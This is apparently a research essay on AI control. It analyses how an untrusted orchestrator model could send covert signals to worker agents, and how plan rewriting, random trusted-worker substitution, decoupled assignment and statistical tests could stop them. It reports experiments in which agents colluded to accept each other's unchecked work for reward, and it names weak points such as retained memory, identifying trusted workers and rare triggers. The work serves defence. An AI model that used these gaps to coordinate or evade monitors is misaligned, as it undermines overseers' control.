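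The players needed many rounds, a memory of them and news of each result, and a migration worker that starts fresh has none of these. When Dineen and colleagues removed the customer's history, the customer was right only 26% of the time, even with the original messages. Starting each worker afresh therefore provides much of the protection that paraphrasing does not. However, the last eight rounds of history were enough to bring accuracy back to 95.6%, so a company that resumes old workers or lets them keep notes could lose this protection quickly.

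Plans also need rewriting when the workers are fresh. In another experiment, Dineen and colleagues gave copies of Sol four sentences about the weather and asked them to match each one to a number. Senders and receivers both ranked the sentences from clear skies to thunderstorms, so a receiver with no experience got every answer right. Shared expectations helped much less with sentences about inspections. An overseer should be especially careful with labels that have a natural ranking, such as "minor" and "urgent", and either assign them by rule or leave them out.

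The rewriter in these games was as capable as the players. A trusted model would usually be weaker, and might erase more of the signal or more of the content. Even Sol often failed to keep the content intact. Dineen and colleagues judged only 28 of 160 rewrites to be faithful, meaning that the report fully supported the original message and the rewrite preserved its facts. In some of the other 132 cases the original had already gone beyond the report, but in some the rewriter changed facts, for example by describing available logs as logs that somebody was reviewing. On the 28 faithful rewrites, the customer's correct answers fell from 28 to 12.

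### What the task needs still gets through

After these operations, the plan must still specify the worker's task. The orchestrator decides whether to merge two steps, whether to add a seventh subtask for the documentation and which risks to mention. The program can't replace these choices without planning the migration itself. They can carry messages in the same way as the bidders' choice of licences, which worked just as well when the digits in the bids were ordinary.

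Sometimes an honest plan has to depend on the private fact. If nobody will review the code this week, a careful orchestrator might add a subtask in which one worker checks another's changes. The requirements then depend on whether there is a review, so $I(T;R)$ is no longer zero, and every worker that sees the extra subtask can guess that there won't be one. The company could always include the check, which would add some work in weeks when the code is reviewed, or it could avoid telling the orchestrator whether a review will happen.

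Limiting the orchestrator's control over what a plan contains would also help. A company that regularly migrates databases could set the usual steps in advance and ask an engineer to approve any change to them. That would be hard for jobs nobody has done before, where an orchestrator is most useful.

A rewriter can also remove something important. Suppose the description of C1 says to keep the old customer numbers because a delivery firm still uses them. A weaker model doing the rewriting may treat the reason as optional. The worker might still keep the numbers without the reason, but if the rewriter drops the whole instruction, deliveries fail, and nothing in the new description shows that anything is missing. The company can reduce this risk by putting firm requirements in separate fields that the rewriter may not change, although the orchestrator's original wording can then also reach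 the worker through those fields.

None of this affects signals between workers, because a program that rewrites only plans never touches the files they pass on.

### Measuring the cost

The company can easily calculate the cost of a fixed schedule, but it has to run jobs to measure how rewriting plans affects quality. It could collect plans that an engineer or a trusted model wrote for past migrations, and run each job with both the original plan and the rewritten one. Plans from the untrusted orchestrator would make the comparison hard to interpret, because a change in the results could mean that rewriting had removed either a useful detail or a covert signal.

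Small losses take many runs to detect. If 90% of jobs succeed with the original plans and 85% with the rewritten ones, the company needs nearly 700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It would be easier to list the requirements in the original descriptions and count how many remain after rewriting. If the rewriter keeps all of 300 requirements, its true rate of loss is probably below 1%. This check misses losses of clarity, but it can be done without running the workers and shows which kinds of detail disappear.

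The company should also test the operations one at a time. Canonical form and neutral labels probably reduce performance very little when each description is complete. Random order should also have little effect on workers that start fresh, but a worker that keeps its history may do worse if it has to switch between the orders code and the customers code. An engineer who wants to see the orders code first can add that to the requirements, and the program will randomise the rest of the order.

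The company can measure the effect of rewriting by repeating the test in which the orchestrator tries to convey a random bit, with the rewriter in place. If workers keep any memory between jobs, the test should run for many rounds. At round 20 of the three games with rewriting, the customers were still behind those in the matching games without it, so a company that stopped there would have overestimated its protection.

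## Substituting trusted workers and separating planning from assignment

Rewriting a plan can't remove the information workers need, and two workers that share a focal point can coordinate without a signal from the plan. A company can also use trusted worker substitution, in which its software replaces some randomly chosen untrusted workers with trusted models without the orchestrator's knowledge. A trusted worker does its subtask honestly regardless of any signal it receives, so a scheme that relied on the worker it replaced should fail.

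### The chance that every necessary worker remains

Suppose a harmful outcome needs $k$ particular workers to cooperate, and the software replaces each one independently with probability $s$. The probability that all $k$ remain untrusted is

$$(1-s)^k$$

| Workers needed | 10% replaced | 20% replaced | 30% replaced | 50% replaced |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% | 49% | 25% |
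| 3 | 73% | 51% | 34% | 13% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 17% | 3% |

In the migration, worker 3's flaw in the orders code depends on worker 2's gap in the tests. At a replacement rate of 20%, both workers stay in place 64% of the time. At the same rate, a scheme that needed three workers would keep them all 51% of the time. At a rate of 30%, a scheme that needed five would keep them all 17% of the time.

The formula assumes that the scheme needs every one of the $k$ workers. If any one of three workers could do the harm alone, the company is safe only when it has replaced all three. At a replacement rate of 20%, that happens in 0.8% of migrations. Even a rate of 90% would leave at least one untrusted worker in 27% of migrations. If the scheme needs any two of the three, a rate of 20% leaves at least two untrusted workers in 90% of migrations.

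Substitution also doesn't prevent workers from unknowingly contributing to harm. A trusted worker asked for a nightly copy of the customers table would make it, just as an untrusted one would. But substitution does work against two workers that coordinate without a signal by both picking the oldest module.

The company can do better than independent draws by always replacing exactly one of three workers, chosen at random. Harm that needs all three then can't happen, whereas independent draws at the same average rate would leave all three in place 30% of the time. If the harm needs two particular workers, both stay in place 33% of the time, compared with 44% under independent draws. Replacing either the whole team or nobody is the worst method, because the whole team then stays in place as often as a single worker would.

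A group that stays intact half the time will almost certainly succeed within ten jobs if nobody notices its failures. Over many jobs, protection therefore depends on catching failed attempts. If worker 3 leaves its flaw and a trusted worker runs the tests, the tests should expose the flaw.

The risk of exposure may also deter workers. As in the email game, a worker should wait if it is too likely to be acting alone, and substitution makes the chance of that at least $s$. If $s$ is 20%, a worker that needs one partner should wait if it would lose more than four times as much by acting alone as it could gain by acting together. A worker that starts fresh can't consider this risk unless it knows about the policy, so the company should announce that it replaces workers and hide only which ones. It is unclear how much such a loss would deter a model, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident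 gave up their own tasks when a peer asked.

### Replacing one of two partners

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when a new agent replaces one that has already colluded. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of the partner's tool calls, but the logs were far too long to send through the channel between them. An agent that followed the rules therefore had to reject everything. The reward depended on whether the verdict matched the quality of the work, so accepting usually earned a higher reward. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

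Once a pair had done this twice, he saved its history. He then erased one agent's memory, which put a fresh agent in its place, and let the pair continue. He did this with 15 histories for each of three models. These are the results over the next five episodes after the reward had stopped:

| Model | Remaining agent still accepted | Newcomer accepted | Both accepted |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-6-Luna | 73% | 0% | 0% |
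| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent eliminated an outcome that required both. But if a single acceptance had been enough to let bad code through, most of the risk would have remained. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new didn't change how often it accepted, so keeping the replacement secret didn't matter for this habit.

When the reward continued, however, the newcomers rejected at first and then learned that accepting earned the reward. Within five episodes, mutual acceptance had returned in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When Cahyono replaced both agents, it returned in 2, 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively, so the remaining agent's habit sped up the return for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini.

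These newcomers were fresh copies of the same model, and a trusted model might have resisted the reward. The agents also had an excuse for breaking the rule, since nobody could follow it and get any work approved. When Cahyono let complete logs through, the colluding pairs immediately began rejecting faulty work in all but two of 135 cases. Still, erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the behaviour in every pair. The experiment is therefore a reason to start trusted workers afresh for each job, and not to reward them for approving work they haven't been able to check.

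### If the trusted model is too weak

Trusted models are usually weaker, so they may do the work less well. Suppose a trusted worker fails a subtask 10 percentage points more often than an untrusted one. With three workers doing two subtasks each, a replacement rate of 20% adds at least one failure to about 11% of migrations.

A weak worker may also let the harm through by mistake. If the replacement would miss the problem with probability $r$, the chance that the scheme succeeds is no longer $(1-s)^k$ but

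$$(1-s+sr)^k$$

With three necessary workers, a replacement rate of 20% and an $r$ of 30%, this is 64% instead of 51%. If the trusted model misses every such problem, substitution offers no protection.

Dividing the work may make weak models more useful. Wu and Lu tested six small models on eight sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and planning. The best model averaged 39.2 when it handled whole tasks alone. When a trained planner divided the tasks and one worker handled each subtask, the average was 50.4. Part of the gain came from training the planner and choosing a suitable worker for each subtask. None of the tasks was as large as moving a shop to a new database.

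The company could also limit substitution to subtasks the trusted model does well. If the trusted model can convert tests but can't rewrite the orders code, replacing the tester still spoils a scheme that needs both workers. However, an orchestrator with information about the trusted model's limits can identify which workers will always be untrusted.

### Hiding the workers from the planner

An orchestrator that knew which workers were trusted could give them only harmless subtasks. In Claude Code, the orchestrator's plan can set the model for each worker, so the company's software would have to override that setting. The software should randomly choose which subtasks go to trusted workers only after the orchestrator has finished planning. The orchestrator could also identify a trusted worker afterward if its code looks different or takes longer to arrive. It is safest if the orchestrator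 neither chooses the workers nor learns which ones were used.

Existing systems vary a lot in how much information the orchestrator has about its workers. In *ODSA* (2026), every worker is a fresh call to the orchestrator's own model, so the orchestrator does not choose between workers. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator reads a profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools, then picks a worker for each subtask.

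Names can affect these choices. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave orchestrators four workers, one of which had a risky goal. When the workers came from several model families, orchestrators gave the worker from their own family a share of tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split. When the labels showing which workers belonged to the family were reversed, the risky worker received work in 78% of tasks, up from 62%. The models behind the labels may have contributed to the increase, because they changed along with the labels in the example the paper gives.

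Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three different agent programs. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements, but the score for harm at the end of the task fell in only one program and rose slightly in the other two. Proving that the labels were genuine raised that score in all three.

Wu and Lu's *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, from October 2026, comes closest to separating planning from assignment completely. The system works in four steps:

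1. A planner divides the task into subtasks without any information about the workers.
2. A separate program, the matcher, estimates how well the available workers could do each subtask. It sends the planner six numbers per subtask, none of which identifies a worker.
3. The planner decides how many workers each subtask gets and how they should work together, for example by debating.
4. The matcher picks the workers.

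The matcher knows how each worker did on about 56,000 test tasks. To score worker $w$ on subtask $s$, it calculates

$$\hat{u}_w(s)=\sum_j \alpha_j(s)\,o_{w,j}$$

where $o_{w,j}$ is 1 if the worker solved test task $j$ and 0 if it didn't, and the weights $\alpha_j(s)$ add up to 1 and are larger for test tasks that resemble the subtask. If three test tasks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a worker that solved the first and last scores 0.7.

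| System | Average score | Worker calls per task | Score with new workers |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Wu and Lu's system | 51.5 | 5.35 | 50.2 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 49.1 | 5.63 | not tested |
| All workers independently | 46.0 | 7.00 | 47.5 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 6.16 | 40.9 |
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 1.00 | 40.8 |

Conductor chooses its own workers, while MAS-Orchestra plans for a single worker model. Wu and Lu replaced all the workers with four models the planner had never worked with. Their system lost 1.3 points and Conductor lost 3.1 (last column).

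Wu and Lu built the system to cope with changing workers and to make training more informative, and they ran no safety tests. None of their comparisons changes only whether the planner knows the workers, so we don't know exactly how much that restriction reduces performance. But the results make it hard to argue that a planner has to choose its own workers to do well.

The six numbers sent back to the planner are a weak point for an overseer. They include measures of how strong the best worker is and how much others could add, so they might reveal that a weaker trusted model has joined the pool. The company could leave them out. The version that scored 50.4 didn't need them, because it skipped the planner's choices in the third step and gave every subtask to one worker. It scored only 1.1 points less than the full system and used 1.68 worker calls per task instead of 5.35.

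The wording of a subtask is another link, because it determines the scores and therefore who gets the work. An orchestrator familiar with the matcher might be able to steer a subtask to a particular worker. To prevent this, the company could calculate the scores from the plan's canonical form and pick at random among workers with nearly equal scores. Letting the matcher learn from results raised Wu and Lu's average from 51.3 to 52.9 over 15,000 tasks, but it also gives untrusted workers some influence over future assignments, so the company should be careful about allowing it.

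In the migration, separating planning from assignment removes the orchestrator's choice among 90 assignments, which could carry 6.5 bits. It also makes the order of subtasks less useful for signalling. If the software forms the pairs at random, O1 and C2 go to the same worker in only one migration out of five. But the orchestrator can still signal through labels and descriptions without knowing who will receive them, because any copy of the model can read them. Separation therefore complements rewriting, and it improves safety most when some of the workers are trusted.

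### Workers from different model families

A company without a suitable trusted model could instead use untrusted models from several developers. These share fewer habits than copies of one model do. In the word game, signals between different models often got through, but less reliably than signals between copies. In the formula for weak replacements, $r$ would then be the chance that a model from another family joins the coordination.

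That chance can be high when the models have the same incentive. In Cahyono's experiment, while the reward stayed in place, mutual acceptance returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model from the remaining colluder. It appeared in 38 of 90 runs with the same mix of models but no remaining colluder. The newcomer's model made a large difference. When the remaining colluder was GPT-6-Luna or Gemini, mutual acceptance returned in 27 of 30 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer, but in only 13 of 30 runs that paired GPT-6-Luna with Gemini.

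Models from different families also make many of the same honest mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random errors would have matched a third of the time. After allowing for accuracy, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different developers. The models are now old, but if this trend has continued, mixing today's best models provides less variety than you would expect from the number of developers.

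In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. They had AI agents built on models from several developers write the program instead, which produced 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. They then ran every version on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

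Mixing still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when three programs voted on each answer. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, whose 10,469 failures contributed 218 to the original average of 387. The share that made no errors improved less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three.

These errors were unintentional, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often models from different families would collude. It suggests, though, that a mixed team catches mistakes better than a team of copies. Mao and colleagues found a similar effect when a worker contradicted risky advice. The orchestrator still preferred the advice in 24% of tasks when the correction came from the same family, and in 3% when it came from a different one.

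### Substitution as a test

Substitution can help an overseer detect a scheme as well as disrupt it. The company can save plans and run each one twice in a test copy of the shop, once with untrusted workers and once with trusted ones. It can also give untrusted workers both the original plans and rewritten versions, then compare the results. If bad outcomes, such as missing security checks, are more common with untrusted workers or original plans, there may be a covert signal.

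This takes a lot of runs because bad outcomes should be rare. To have an 80% chance of telling the rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart at the 5% significance level, each arm of the comparison needs about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. For rates of 2% and 0.5%, that is about 860 runs per arm, or 1,720 in total. If each run used 1.5 million tokens, the point at which Claude Code shows its warning, the test would use 2.6 billion. More common kinds of misconduct need far fewer runs. If one type of worker skips a minor check 20% of the time and the other 10%, about 200 runs per arm are enough.

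Using the same plans in both arms prevents a few unusually hard plans from distorting the result. Cahyono similarly resumed each saved history under every condition. Pairing the plans doesn't greatly reduce the number of runs needed here, though, because two versions of the same run will rarely both go wrong.

Everyday substitution produces some of this evidence as a by-product. If a company that runs many similar jobs used a trusted tester in a random fifth of them, it would still need only about 1,720 jobs in total to distinguish a 2% rate with its usual testers from a 0.5% rate with trusted ones.

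### Telling a signal from a difference in skill

Comparing untrusted with trusted workers can mislead because the trusted workers are usually weaker. Their honest mistakes may look like misconduct, or may hide misconduct by the others. Comparing original with rewritten plans can also mislead, because rewriting can drop a useful detail or clarify a confusing description.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) found a similar flaw in tests of monitors that detect collusion. The experimenters had instructed all the colluding agents and none of the honest ones to collude, so a monitor could score well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent had acted on it. The paper's remedy is to include agents that receive the same instruction and refuse.

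An overseer can similarly separate skill from signalling by crossing the two comparisons. It runs untrusted and trusted workers, each with original and rewritten plans, and calculates

$$D=(p_{UO}-p_{UR})-(p_{TO}-p_{TR})$$

where $p$ is the rate of bad outcomes, $U$ and $T$ stand for untrusted and trusted workers, and $O$ and $R$ for original and rewritten plans. $D$ measures how much more rewriting improves the untrusted workers' results than the trusted workers'. These invented rates show how different explanations would affect it:

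| Explanation | Untrusted, original | Untrusted, rewritten | Trusted, original | Trusted, rewritten | $D$ |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Trusted workers are weaker | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| They are weaker, and rewriting drops details | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Covert signal, equal skill | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| Covert signal, and trusted workers are weaker | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.5 |

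In the last row, an overseer who tried only the original plans would see the same 2.5% from both types of worker and conclude that nothing was wrong. The other two groups show that rewriting the plans helps only the untrusted workers.

This calculation resembles the gap between receiver and overseer in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Here the trusted worker takes the overseer's place, since it gets the same plan but shouldn't act on a hidden signal.

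The crossed design needs more runs. Detecting the signal in the third row takes about 1,200 runs in each of the four groups, or 4,800 in total. In the last row, the trusted workers' mistakes add noise, which raises the total to about 11,600.

$D$ can differ from zero without a signal if clearer descriptions help one model more than the other. The company can reduce this problem by changing only the order and labels for the test. It can also repeat the test with plans written by an engineer. If $D$ is just as large with those plans, the orchestrator isn't signalling.

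### Signals too rare to sample

If 300 runs produce no bad outcome, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad outcomes under test conditions is below about 1%. A worker that misbehaved in one job out of 1,000 would have a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without misbehaving. The overseer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

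For a fixed number of runs, testing more distinct plans also raises the chance of including one with a signal. Suppose one plan in 100 contains a signal, and workers always act on it. Running 300 different plans once each gives a 95% chance of including at least one with a signal, while running 30 plans ten times each gives a 26% chance.

A company can make a rare signal more common in tests by correctly guessing what triggers it. Say bad outcomes occur in 2% of jobs instead of 0.5%, and the extra 1.5 points all come from the one week in ten when nobody reviews the code. In those weeks the rate is 15.5%. If the company tells the orchestrator before every test run that there will be no review, 50 to 60 runs per arm should be enough to detect the difference, instead of 860. This won't help with a trigger nobody has thought of, or with an orchestrator that recognises the test.

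Randomly substituting trusted workers during real work can be effective even if the company hasn't found the trigger. If the orchestrator signals once a year and the scheme needs three workers, a 20% replacement rate still gives the company a 49% chance that at least one of the three is trusted that day.
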